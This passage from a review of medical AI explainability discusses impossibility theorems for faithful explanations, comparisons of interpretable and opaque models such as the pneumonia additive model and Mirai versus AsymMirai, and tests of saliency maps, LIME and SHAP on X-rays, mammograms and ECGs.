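The bigger drawback is that the average no longer describes the model that the hospital uses. Suppose the hospital's model relies on worst perimeter twice as much as on worst area. That could matter if the software that measures perimeter developed a fault, but the averaged ranking would show the two features as tied. By the strict definition above, the tie is not faithful, since the model scores one feature higher. Caraker and colleagues count it as faithful in a weaker sense, because a tie never puts the features in the wrong order. For someone debugging a deployed model, they advise reporting that model's own scores with a warning that they are unstable.

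Averaging is therefore useful to a researcher who wants to know which measurements tend to matter for breast cancer, but less useful to a doctor who wants to know what the software she is using relied on.

### A four-way limit on complete explanations

The second proof covers every kind of explanation, including written ones. Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that four things cannot all hold at once: the task is complex, the model performs well, the explanation is short enough for people to follow, and the explanation is completely faithful. They call this a quadrilemma.

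They derive it from an inequality. For an input x (such as a chest X-ray), a correct output y (such as a diagnosis) and an explanation e, the inequality is

−log₂ Q(y|x) + L·|e| + 2 log₂(L·|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Averaging both sides over all patients gives the version for a whole task. The terms are as follows:

- **Prediction error, −log₂ Q(y|x).** Q(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct output. This is the same penalty that developers use in training, but measured in bits. If the model gives the right diagnosis a probability of 0.83, the error is 0.27 bits. If it gives 0.5, the error is 1 bit.
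- **Explanation length, L·|e|.** |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, and L is the largest number of bits needed for one character. For plain English text, L is 7.
- **A small overhead, 2 log₂(L·|e| + 1).** A computer needs a few extra bits to know where the explanation ends. For an explanation of 1,000 bits, this adds about 20.
- **Complexity of the task, C(y|x).** This is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the correct output when given the input. Mathematicians call it conditional Kolmogorov complexity.
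- **A constant, c.** It depends on the choice of programming language and of the program that reads explanations, but not on the model or the patient.

The proof relies on defining a completely faithful explanation as a text from which a fixed program can calculate the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. Once a computer has used such an explanation to calculate the model's probabilities for a case, it needs only a short code to identify the correct output, and the better the model's prediction, the shorter the code. The explanation and the code together amount to a program that produces the correct output, so their combined length cannot be much less than C(y|x), the length of the shortest such program.

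If a task is complex and the model predicts well, the explanation has to be long. Suzuki and Wang assume only that nobody can follow an explanation that is too long, without trying to define when one is interpretable. A person who read nonstop for a year would get through about 4 billion bits of English text. The weights of a language model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, take up 56 billion bits. The weights and code of such a model are a completely faithful explanation of it, but nobody could read them in a decade.

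This comparison shows that one particular explanation is too long, but a much shorter one might exist. Whether it does depends on C(y|x), which Suzuki and Wang say is practically impossible to calculate for a complex task. They hypothesize that no short program can do what language models do, and their main evidence is that nobody has managed to generate good text with simpler methods. The hypothesis is plausible for general conversation but less obvious for a narrow medical task, where a five-point score can sometimes make useful predictions.

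### How far the inequality constrains a diagnosis

The inequality is almost uninformative for a yes-or-no diagnosis, because a very short program can print either of the two possible outputs. C(y|x) therefore never exceeds a small constant, however difficult the disease is to recognise. The unknown constant c could easily be larger than everything else in the inequality.

The definition of a completely faithful explanation also shows this. Suppose the X-ray network gives a man a 0.83 probability of pneumonia. The text "0.83" takes up 28 bits and counts as completely faithful, because a computer can recover the probabilities of both outputs from it (the other must be 0.17). If the network calculates more decimal places, the text needs a few more digits. But the text doesn't tell a doctor why the film scored 0.83. Suzuki and Wang's definition covers only what a model will output for a case,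 so their theorem does not show whether the reasons for that output are available.

The inequality is more informative for a model that drafts a written radiology report. The number of possible reports is vast, and a good one may contain many details that no short program could work out from the film. Suppose the shortest program for a certain report needs 5,000 bits and the model's prediction error is 1,000 bits. Ignoring the constant, a completely faithful explanation would need almost 4,000 bits, or about 570 characters.

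That is not very long, and it has an upper limit, because a program can always produce a report by containing its text. If the report has 2,000 characters, C(y|x) can be at most about 14,000 bits, so the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the report. At the average reading speed that Suzuki and Wang cite, 2,000 characters take less than two minutes to read. A completely faithful explanation might have to be far longer, because it must also fix the probability of every report the model could have written, but the inequality does not prove this.

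Suzuki and Wang add that their result also covers a model's inner workings if its internal values are counted as part of the output. Suppose the X-ray network calculates ten million intermediate numbers on the way to 0.83. The explanation must then reproduce those numbers too. The network always gets the same numbers from the same film, so there is no prediction error if the aim is to explain the network's own numbers. The explanation must therefore be about as long as the shortest program that can produce them all. At 16 bits each, the numbers fill 160 million bits, which would take two weeks to read without sleep.

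Again, this is an upper bound, and the shortest program may be much smaller. In this case, though, the inequality could rule out a readable explanation of a yes-or-no model, but only for someone who wants to account for every intermediate number. A radiologist would usually be satisfied to know which few of those numbers determined the answer and what they represented in the film.

### Simpler explanations must be wrong somewhere

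Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler model that stands in for the original. Rao also measures complexity by the length of the shortest program, but applies this measure to the model's whole rule for turning inputs into outputs. The main theorem is that an explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs.

If a simpler explanation gave the same output as the model for every possible input, its program would also be a program for the model. It would then be shorter than the model's shortest possible program, which is impossible. This is a precise version of Cynthia Rudin's argument that a completely faithful explanation would be the model itself. Unlike the inequality above, the theorem has some force for yes-or-no models, because a rule that sorts millions of films can be very complex even if each answer is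 a single word.

Still, the theorem guarantees only that a simpler explanation will be wrong about the model's output for at least one input. It might disagree with the X-ray network on one film in three, which would concern a doctor, or only on one strange image that no hospital will ever produce, which would not. The theorem also applies only to explanations simpler than the shortest version of the model, which may be far shorter than the model's list of parameters.

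Rao also shows that, for models whose output changes smoothly, the complexity of an accurate explanation can grow exponentially with the number of features. A table that covers ten values of each feature needs 100,000 entries for five features, but 10³⁰ for the 30 features in the Wisconsin data. Complexity grows much more slowly as the permitted error shrinks. These results are about the hardest models of their kind, and a smooth model can also be very simple. But they suggest that using fewer features simplifies an explanation more than allowing a larger error does.

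According to Rao, explanations can be much simpler if they cover only a limited range of inputs. A model may behave in a complicated way across all adults but be nearly linear for men in their seventies with mild pneumonia. A doctor with such a patient could use the simpler explanation, as long as she knew where it stopped being accurate.

### Correlated inputs and interacting parameters

Correlated inputs and interacting parameters are separate problems, and a model can have either without the other, but people who call medical models inexplicable often mention them together.

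Anyone can see exactly how the risk score 3a + b works. But if a and b are strongly correlated and the developer retrains the model on new patients, the next version may well be a + 3b. The attribution impossibility therefore applies even to completely transparent models. It shows that the data cannot determine which of several good models to use, and so which feature deserves the credit, but it does not show that people cannot know what a model does.

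A designer can often avoid this by keeping only one feature from each correlated group, which makes the ranking more stable, though the model may lose some useful information. This part of the problem is therefore contingent for the people who build the model. But a cancer researcher can't learn whether area or perimeter matters more in the disease by removing area from the model. She would need other evidence, such as an experiment that changes one without the other.

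Interactions between inputs can make a model hard to explain even when the inputs are unrelated. For example, a rule might predict disease whenever an odd number of 30 uncorrelated yes-or-no findings are present. Changing any one finding reverses the answer, but knowing only one doesn't help predict it. A list of importance scores would be useless because all 30 findings would tie, even though the rule itself can be stated in one sentence.

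A table that gave a randomly chosen answer for every combination of the 30 findings, instead of following that rule, would have over a billion entries and no pattern to summarise. Rao singles out random functions of this sort as inherently unexplainable, because any much simpler account must contain substantial errors. A person could read the whole table and understand nothing from it. If a disease worked this way, no model could learn it from a few thousand patients, because patients with one combination of findings would provide no information about patients with another. A model that predicts well for new patients must therefore have found some regularity, though that regularity may be too complicated for a person to follow.

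The parameters of a neural network interact as well, and no single weight has a meaning of its own. If the 1,000 units of a layer are put in any other order and their weights are moved to match, the outputs stay exactly the same. A list of weights is therefore a poor explanation, but this doesn't make the network's behaviour irreducibly opaque. Rao, like Suzuki and Wang, measures the shortest description of what a model does, and ten million interacting parameters could have a short description or a very long one. Proving that a medical model's opacity is irreducible in this way would require showing that every adequate description of it is too long for people to follow, and none of these proofs does that for an actual medical model.

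### Explanations that the proofs leave open

Suzuki and Wang's theorem covers only completely faithful explanations. They leave measuring partial faithfulness and finding its limits to future work, and they recommend explaining just the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. For example, a short statement can accurately report whether the X-ray network's answer depends on hospital markings. The theorem doesn't guarantee a useful partial explanation for every question, but it is no reason to stop looking for one.

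Explanations of groups of features avoid much of the trouble with rankings. Radius, perimeter and area all measure the size of the nuclei, so a developer can add up their scores and report how much size contributed, regardless of which of the three the model relied on most. Caraker and colleagues recommend this kind of report, with a warning that the order within the group is arbitrary. Little is lost for most clinical purposes, since a pathologist would think of large nuclei as one finding anyway. Groups are less natural when correlated features have different medical meanings. For example, a doctor may want to know whether a model used creatinine or urea, because urea can rise for reasons other than kidney failure.

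The attribution impossibility does not rule out a faithful and complete ranking of features for a single trained model, which is what a hospital normally runs. That model has definite scores, and a ranking based on them can lack only stability. This may not matter to a doctor who wants to understand today's prediction, but it will matter when the manufacturer releases an update or when two hospitals compare versions trained on different patients. If the explanation attributes a patient's risk to creatinine in March and, after an update, to urea in April, a doctor may wrongly think that something about the patient has changed.

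*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proves a different theorem, which does apply to single models. It covers methods, such as SHAP, whose scores have two properties. The scores add up to the difference between the model's prediction and a baseline, such as its average prediction, and if one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sum of theirs. The theorem shows that, for flexible models such as neural networks, these scores can be no better than random guessing as a guide to how the model behaves near a particular input.

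A model with only one feature shows how this can happen. Suppose it predicts a patient's risk from urea alone, its average prediction is 9%, and its prediction for a certain patient is 30%. The scores must add up to the difference between the two, so urea gets all 21 percentage points. It gets the same score whether the model's risk curve is rising or falling at the patient's urea level. A doctor who infers from the score that a lower urea would have meant a lower predicted risk may therefore be wrong.

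She can find out by changing the urea value and running the model again, which requires no attribution method. When features are correlated, though, she must decide what else to change. If she lowers urea and leaves creatinine high, she may be describing a kind of patient who was rare in the training data, and the model's output may be unreliable. If she lowers both, she will learn how the model responds to better kidney function, but not which measurement it relied on.

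## Whether a transparent model can replace an opaque one

Researchers can test more directly whether a medical model has to be opaque by building an interpretable model for the same task and comparing the two on the same patients. If the interpretable model predicts equally well, the other model's opacity was contingent, because its developers could have avoided it with a different design.

### The case against a trade-off

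Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a "myth" that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Many researchers expect interpretable models to be less accurate than opaque ones, and DARPA, the US defence research agency, illustrated this belief with a chart showing more accurate methods as less explainable. Rudin points out that the chart had no units on its axes and did not come from any data.

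Her claim is strongest for tables of data whose features are already meaningful, such as age or blood pressure. She argues that when such data is well prepared, neural networks and large collections of decision trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. On a project to predict electrical failures in New York, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Her team gained much more by studying what the models were doing, which revealed problems in the data and false assumptions about where it came from. A comparison that trains each method once on a fixed dataset does not measure this gain.

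Rudin also discusses COMPAS, a secret score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 inputs, but a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences did about as well on data from Florida. If clerks enter 1% of the inputs wrongly, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one mistake. However, Rudin thinks people could understand COMPAS if its owner published it. The example is good evidence that secrecy can be pointless, but not much evidence about large neural networks.

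Interpretable models can also be harder to build. Finding a good short list of rules requires balancing errors against length, for example by keeping an extra rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Searching all the possible lists is computationally hard, and someone with medical knowledge must decide which features make sense. Rudin thinks the effort is worthwhile for high-stakes decisions, though many organisations employ nobody who can do it. She concedes that deep learning has a major advantage on images, where she claims only that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

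### A pneumonia model with a dangerous rule

In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a transparent model. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

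The project still decided against using the neural networks on patients. Another method had produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that kept these patients' death rate low.

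The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it but could not tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have survived more often because doctors treated them aggressively.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a generalised additive model to one of the project's datasets. This kind of model has a curve for each feature, which anyone can look at, and adds up the values from the curves. Theirs had terms for 46 individual features and for the joint effects of ten pairs of features. They trained it on 9,847 patients and tested it on 4,352.

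The sum starts from a baseline of about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. The logistic function turns the total into a probability, as in logistic regression. The table below shows the sum for an invented patient whose other terms cancel out. The values for age, temperature and blood pressure are roughly those on the published curves, and the value for asthma is made up.

| Term | Points | Running total | Risk of death |
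|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | −2.20 | 10% |
| Age 86 | +0.35 | −1.85 | 14% |
| Temperature above 41.5°C | +1.00 | −0.85 | 30% |
| Very low diastolic blood pressure | +1.00 | +0.15 | 54% |
| Asthma | −0.30 | −0.15 | 46% |

A doctor who sees the last row can object to it, and the developers can set the asthma term to zero. That stops the model from treating asthma as protective, but it doesn't show how dangerous pneumonia is for someone with asthma who stays at home, because hospitals rarely send such patients home.

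The curves revealed other problems too. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably for the same reason as asthma. A later conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that the 1990s network had probably also learned the chest-pain pattern, but nobody knew because it wasn't in the readable rules. The heart-rate curve had such a strange shape that the researchers checked the records and found that heart rate was recorded as zero for 91% of patients, because staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal.

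The additive model did not have to give up accuracy for any of this. Caruana and colleagues report these AUCs for pneumonia deaths and for a second task, predicting which patients will return to hospital within 30 days:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
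| Random forest (opaque) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (opaque) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The comparison does not include a neural network. The 1990s networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia dataset, so they would perform about as well as the additive model.

### A transparent model with 4,456 terms

The model for hospital readmission is a much weaker example of transparency. It uses 3,956 features and has 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that experts cannot carefully examine every term in a model this large, and instead describe the six terms that most raised the predicted risk for each of three patients.

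One of these patients had a predicted risk of 93%, about 4.95 points above the baseline. The six terms add up to 1.49 points, or 30% of the difference. The other 70% is the net effect of thousands of smaller terms that the explanation leaves out. Four of the six terms count overlapping sets of hospital stays (over the patient's lifetime and in the past 12, six and three months). These features are strongly correlated, so how the model divides credit among them may be largely arbitrary.

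Caruana and colleagues say that usually fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient, which is still far more than a doctor could weigh up during an appointment. Anyone can read a single curve, but the whole model is opaque in the same way as Søgaard's decision tree with a million simple rules. The good AUC therefore shows that a hospital could replace an opaque model with one made of readable parts, which is useful for finding errors, but not that doctors would understand the replacement's answers.

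### Diagnosis by comparison with earlier cases

Images are a harder test, because a single pixel has no medical meaning. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, built a network that judges a breast mass by its edge, which radiologists call the margin. A spiculated margin, with spikes radiating outwards, suggests cancer. The network works as follows:

1. An ordinary neural network divides the image into a grid of 196 patches and describes each patch with 512 numbers.
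2. The model compares every patch with 11 prototypes. These are patches from training images that show a typical spiculated, indistinct or circumscribed (sharply outlined) margin. The closer the numbers, the higher the similarity score.
3. For each prototype, the model averages the nine highest scores.
4. A weighted sum of these averages gives a score for each type of margin.
5. A logistic regression turns the three margin scores into a probability of cancer.

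A radiologist can compare the prototype with the matching patches and decide that they are not alike. But the first step is as opaque as it is in any other image network. She can see that the model treats two patches as similar without knowing what the 512 numbers measure or in what respect the patches are supposed to match.

An early version predicted well but relied on parts of the image unrelated to the margin. To correct this, a radiologist marked the relevant areas on 30 images, and the researchers penalised the model during training for relying on other areas. A companion paper, *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning* (2021), reports that the final model classified margins at least as well as a standard opaque network. The opaque network had a slight advantage in this comparison because Barnett and colleagues picked the version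 of it that did best on the test images.

The model predicted cancer with an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.91 for radiologists. The test set had only 78 images, so both figures are uncertain. Barnett and colleagues also left out 620 of the 1,136 masses they collected, mostly because other tissue obscured the margin, so the model covers less than half of them.

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, the philosopher Thomas Grote objects that nobody knows how this model compares with an unconstrained deep learning model. This is a fair objection for predicting cancer, which matters most to patients, but not for classifying margins. He also doubts that the method would work where medical knowledge is less advanced. Barnett and colleagues knew what to build into their model because radiologists already knew that margins matter.

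### Mirai and its simpler rival

Mirai is a neural network, trained on 56,786 patients, that predicts from mammograms whether a woman will develop breast cancer in the next five years. In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) gave it examinations in which one breast was a mirror image of the other. Mirai predicted a low risk every time, even when the images showed lesions that needed attention, so it evidently depends heavily on differences between the left and right breasts.

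They then built a simpler model, AsymMirai, around this finding. It keeps Mirai's first layers, which turn each image into a grid of internal features, and replaces the rest with a comparison of the two breasts. It subtracts one breast's features from those at the matching place in the other and finds the area where they differ most. It does this for the two standard views, from above and from an angle, and averages the results to get the risk score. A red box on the mammogram marks the area that determined each result.

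AsymMirai was less accurate than Mirai. Its AUC was 0.79 against Mirai's 0.84 for cancer within one year, and 0.66 against 0.71 for cancer within five years. A direct statistical test found a significant difference at every time span. Donnelly and colleagues call the performance similar and note that the confidence intervals overlap, but intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant, especially when both models score the same women. At five years, Mirai's AUC is 0.21 better than guessing and AsymMirai's is 0.16 better, which is nearly a quarter less. AsymMirai did worse even though its training patients came from the same source as the test patients, while Mirai's did not.

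The two models' scores have a correlation of about 0.7, so left-right differences account for roughly half of the variation in Mirai's scores. Donnelly and colleagues say they cannot explain Mirai's answer when the models disagree.

The red box helps people catch errors. In one false alarm, it showed that AsymMirai had reacted to a badly positioned breast, and in another, to an implant missing from one of the images. Mirai also gave the badly positioned case a high score, but it produced only a number, so nobody could have spotted the reason. Still, the box shows only where the breasts differ in Mirai's internal features, which nobody has named.

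Donnelly and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.92 for predicting cancer within three years among women whose red box stayed in nearly the same place from one screening to the next. This is limited evidence, because only five of these 549 women developed cancer. Their cancer rate was 0.9%, compared with 2.6% in the whole dataset, and in most cases the box stayed in place because little had changed.

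Later models have reused the left-right comparison. *VMRA-MaR* (2025) treats a box that stays in place as a sign of persistent abnormality and gives it extra weight. This is hard to reconcile with the low cancer rate among women whose box stays in place, and it suggests that people can misread a quantity even when they can see it. *Mammo-FM* (2025) describes a rebuilt AsymMirai that learns from Mirai's predictions as well as from actual cancers, so an opaque model helps to train a more transparent one. *STA-Risk* (2025) uses the comparison in a more complex design. It tracks left-right differences over several years with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and reports better predictions than four leading models.

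### What a win or a loss proves

If an interpretable model matches an opaque one, the opacity was avoidable for that task, with those data. The result may not carry over to other tasks. On the two pneumonia datasets from the 1990s, logistic regression was 0.09 behind the neural network in one case and only 0.02 behind in the other. Accuracy also varies between populations. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* reports a score of 0.63 for Mirai among Mexican women, on a scale much like the AUC. A simpler model that is less accurate than Mirai in Atlanta might match it in Mexico City.

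An interpretable model's failure to match an opaque one is weaker evidence than a success, because someone may later find a better interpretable design. AsymMirai's result shows only that one simple use of left-right differences is not enough to match Mirai. In the 1990s, researchers could easily have concluded, wrongly, that accurate pneumonia predictions required a neural network.

A model can perform as well as an opaque one and still be partly opaque itself. Grote calls interpretability "strong" when the whole model is simple, as in a regression or a decision tree, and "moderate" when developers combine deep learning with parts that people can follow. He doubts that strongly interpretable models can replace deep learning where it performs very well. Barnett's network and AsymMirai are moderately interpretable, and each still contains an opaque network that turns images into numbers. Even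 if they had matched every model they were compared with, they would have shown only that part of the opacity was avoidable.

### How much accuracy to give up

The philosopher Alex John London thinks transparency usually doesn't justify using a slightly less accurate model. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes his warning that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice", because less accurate models put patients at risk. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and London believes patients care more about whether a treatment works than about why. A hospital that used AsymMirai instead of Mirai to choose women for extra scans would probably miss some cancers that Mirai would have flagged.

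Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply that an accurate model helps patients only if doctors act on its results. If an opaque model detects 90 out of 100 cancers but doctors follow up only 70% of its warnings, 63 patients benefit. A less accurate model that detects 85 cancers would help 68 patients if doctors followed up 80% of its warnings. These numbers are invented, but they cite research in which people were more likely to reject an algorithm's advice when they found it opaque. They do not want to ban opaque models, but they conclude that always preferring the more accurate model could also lead to deaths.

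The argument depends on how doctors behave, and the results could easily contradict it. A doctor who can see a model's reasons might overrule a correct warning, or accept a false one because the reasons look sensible.

Grote defends interpretability on different grounds. He argues that part of opaque models' lead often comes from quirks of the data that researchers use to rank them, and that constrained models may perform more steadily in new hospitals. He would prefer a model that people understand reasonably well to one that performs superbly under some conditions and fails badly under others. He admits that this is an empirical bet and that better opaque models could prove it wrong. The Mirai comparison is evidence against it, since the opaque model came from elsewhere and still performed better.

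Rudin proposes that regulators forbid companies to use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A weaker version of the proposal would only require companies that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Under the weaker rule, a company selling Mirai would have to report the interpretable model's 0.66 alongside Mirai's 0.71, and each hospital could decide whether the difference justified using a model it could not explain.

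## How well tools explain a model that is already trained

A hospital that chooses an opaque model for its accuracy can still try to explain the model's answers afterwards. If a tool can explain them, the opacity is contingent even when no simpler model predicts as well. Older tools score each input by how much it affected the output. Newer ones search inside the network for quantities that people can name.

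### How saliency maps, LIME and SHAP work

The simplest kind of saliency map shows, for each pixel, how much the network's total z would change if that pixel were slightly brighter. Training uses the same calculus, but applies it to the parameters instead of the pixels. The map covers only tiny changes, and a network that is already confident may barely react to them. A refinement called Integrated Gradients starts from a black image, brightens it in steps until it becomes the real film, and adds up the effects along the way.

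Grad-CAM, the method used in most of the medical tests below, takes many small maps from a late layer of the network, each showing where some pattern occurs. It weights each map by its influence on the diagnosis, adds the maps together and keeps the positive values. The resulting map is coarse, and when Jaheen (2026) applied Grad-CAM to mammograms in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, each cell was about 6 mm across.

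In occlusion, the computer blurs a small window of the image, runs the network again, records how far z falls, then moves the window and repeats. Suppose the X-ray network's z falls from 1.59 to 0.40 when the computer blurs the lower right lung, but doesn't change when it blurs the lettering in the corner. Blurring the lung lowers the probability of pneumonia from 0.83 to 0.60, so the answer seems to depend on something in that part of the lung.

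LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", fits a simple model to the opaque one's behaviour around a single case. For an X-ray, it works roughly like this:

1. The computer divides the film into perhaps 50 patches.
2. It makes 1,000 copies of the film and greys out a random selection of patches in each.
3. It runs the network on every copy.
4. It fits a weighted sum that predicts the network's output from which patches were visible. Copies that resemble the original film count for more.

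The weight of each patch is its importance score. The scores can change with the random selection, and they leave out any effect that depends on two patches together.

SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs. For example, the earlier scores of 12 points for urea and 9 for age could come from a model that predicts 9% on average with no information about the patient, 18% with only his urea, 15% with only his age, and 30% with both. If urea comes first, it adds 9 points and age then adds 12. If age comes first, it adds 6 and urea then adds 15. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives 12 points for urea and 9 for age.

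The final scores don't show that urea matters more once the model has the patient's age. Calculating them exactly also takes a lot of computation, since 30 features have over a billion possible combinations, so software usually uses only a sample of them. To leave a feature out, the software typically replaces its value with values from other patients, which can create combinations of values that no real patient has.

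### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

Some methods produce convincing saliency maps even when there is nothing to explain. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) started with networks that recognised photographs, handwritten digits and items of clothing. They replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels so that a network could only memorise them.

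Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed a great deal when the model's weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced almost the same maps as before. Integrated Gradients was in between. Many of its scores switched from positive to negative, but a person could still make out the bird in the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues point out that some of these maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines and needs no training. On a chest X-ray, such a map would trace the ribs and heart and might look sensible.

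However, the results of these tests depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a version of the test in which each picture contained several objects, but only one determined the label. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and their maps looked clearly different from the ones they produced for a random network. So failing the original test doesn't prove that a method is useless for every task.

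The largest recent medical version of the test used electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) trained 90 networks, ten for each of nine diagnoses, on more than 870,000 ECGs. The networks' average AUC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis. The team then compared 12 attribution methods, including three related to SHAP.

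Methods from different mathematical families produced maps that hardly matched for the same network and the same ECG. When Arends and colleagues kept the method fixed and compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the correlation between maps was typically between 0.41 and 0.65. Equally good networks may really rely on different parts of the heartbeat, as we would expect from the proofs about unstable rankings, so the differences between networks' maps don't necessarily mean the methods are inaccurate.

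SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from many slightly noisy copies of the ECG, produced the most consistent maps, with a correlation of 0.82. But its maps still partly matched the originals after the researchers had randomised a whole network. So did the maps from two other methods, including plain gradients, which had passed the 2018 test. Some of SmoothGrad's consistency may therefore come from the shape of the ECG, which is the same whatever the network has learned.

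### Whether the highlighted region is the disease

Another test of a map is whether its brightest point falls on the disease. Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *MedicalPatchNet* on ten chest X-ray findings that radiologists had outlined by hand. They compared Grad-CAM, applied to a standard network, with their own network, which splits each X-ray into 64 patches, scores each patch separately and averages the scores. In their network, a patch's score is its actual contribution to the answer.

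| Finding | Grad-CAM | Patch network | Radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten findings | 38% | 49% | 81% |
| Enlarged heart | 38% | 27% | 97% |
| Consolidation (lung filled with fluid or pus) | 52% | 48% | 51% |
| Collapsed lung | 20% | 79% | 100% |

The percentages show how often the brightest point, or the point a radiologist chose, fell inside the outline. The figures for collapsed lung come from very few cases. For consolidation, the radiologist did no better than Grad-CAM, so the outlines are not a perfect standard.

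The patch network's maps missed the outline about half the time, although their scores are exact. A map that misses the outline can therefore still show accurately what the network relied on. For an enlarged heart, for example, radiologists outline the whole heart, but a network may need only its edges. In one false alarm for a collapsed lung, the maps from all four methods that Wienholt and colleagues compared highlighted a chest tube. Doctors use these tubes to treat collapsed lungs, so the network had probably learned to use the tube as a shortcut for detecting the condition.

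Wienholt and colleagues make the same point with a thought experiment in which every film with a fracture carries the letter R, every other film carries an L, and a network reads only the letters. A method that correctly highlights the letters would never highlight a fracture, so it would score worse than a method that highlights bones at random and sometimes hits one.

Jaheen tested both the maps and the networks on 1,345 mammogram views with cancer. The peak of the Grad-CAM map landed on or within 5 mm of the cancer in 44% of views of dense breasts and 58% of other views. Dense tissue looks white on a mammogram and can hide a tumour, so the maps were less accurate for the women whose mammograms are harder to read. About half of this gap arose because cancers in dense breasts were more often clusters of tiny calcium specks, which the maps located poorly. The remaining gap was not statistically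 significant after correction for the number of tests.

Jaheen then digitally replaced each cancer with tissue like its surroundings and measured how far the networks' scores fell. The scores fell less in dense breasts, so the networks were relying less on the cancer there. Some of the maps that missed the cancer may therefore have accurately shown what the network relied on.

Developers can also train a network to produce better-looking maps. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a brain-tumour network to give consistent maps when someone flips or crops the scan. The brightest point then fell inside the tumour 36% of the time, up from 27%. But of the maps' scores on three tests of faithfulness, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. For pituitary tumours, the network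 was right in more than 94% of cases, but the map's brightest point fell inside the tumour in less than 13%. Akter and colleagues note that earlier researchers had predicted tumour type in this dataset from parts of the scan outside the tumour.

Faithfulness tests can give different results depending on how they remove parts of an image. A deletion test removes the parts highlighted by the map first and tracks how quickly the network loses confidence. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, which gives a low score. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tried several ways of removing parts of a breast MRI scan. When they painted the parts black, Grad-CAM scored 0.347, barely better than a random map's 0.355. When they made the network ignore the parts instead, Grad-CAM scored 0.336, much better than the random map's 0.512.

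The second result is more believable, because the network's training data had no scans with black squares, which may have disrupted its predictions whichever parts they covered. Poolpol and colleagues used a network that was right only 57% of the time, so their ranking of methods may not hold for more accurate networks. Jaheen replaced the removed pixels with values from neighbouring ones, which looks more natural, and found that removing the most highlighted pixels lowered the score more than removing the least highlighted ones in at least 94% of views. The maps contain information about the networks, but not enough to show which finding decided a particular answer.

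### What an approximation is good for

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued that the available post-hoc explanation methods were unsuitable for supporting decisions about individual patients. Explaining how a model reached its output doesn't show that the output is correct. Ghassemi and colleagues preferred rigorous testing on the developers' own data and on data from elsewhere, and cautioned against making explainability a condition for clinical use.

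Boris Babic and coauthors gave a similar warning the same year in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*. They pointed out that requiring explanations of an opaque model means, in practice, requiring post-hoc explanations. Because these only approximate the model, Babic and coauthors regarded the understanding gained from them as "fool's gold".

In 2025 Hatherley and colleagues replied that an explanation can be useful without copying the model's reasoning, just as scientists learn from idealised models and thought experiments that are literally false. In one study they cite, people who saw post-hoc explanations became better at predicting how a model's output would change with its input. A doctor who can do this understands something about what affects the model's output, even if she can't follow its calculations. Hatherley and colleagues also recommend combining several explanations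 and adding information about how the company designed and tested the product.

They reject the idea that opacity is a single problem with a single solution, which they call the "silver bullet" thesis. This is a sensible response to critics who dismiss a tool because it doesn't solve everything. The tests also count against the critics' strongest claim, that an explanation matches the model only by chance.

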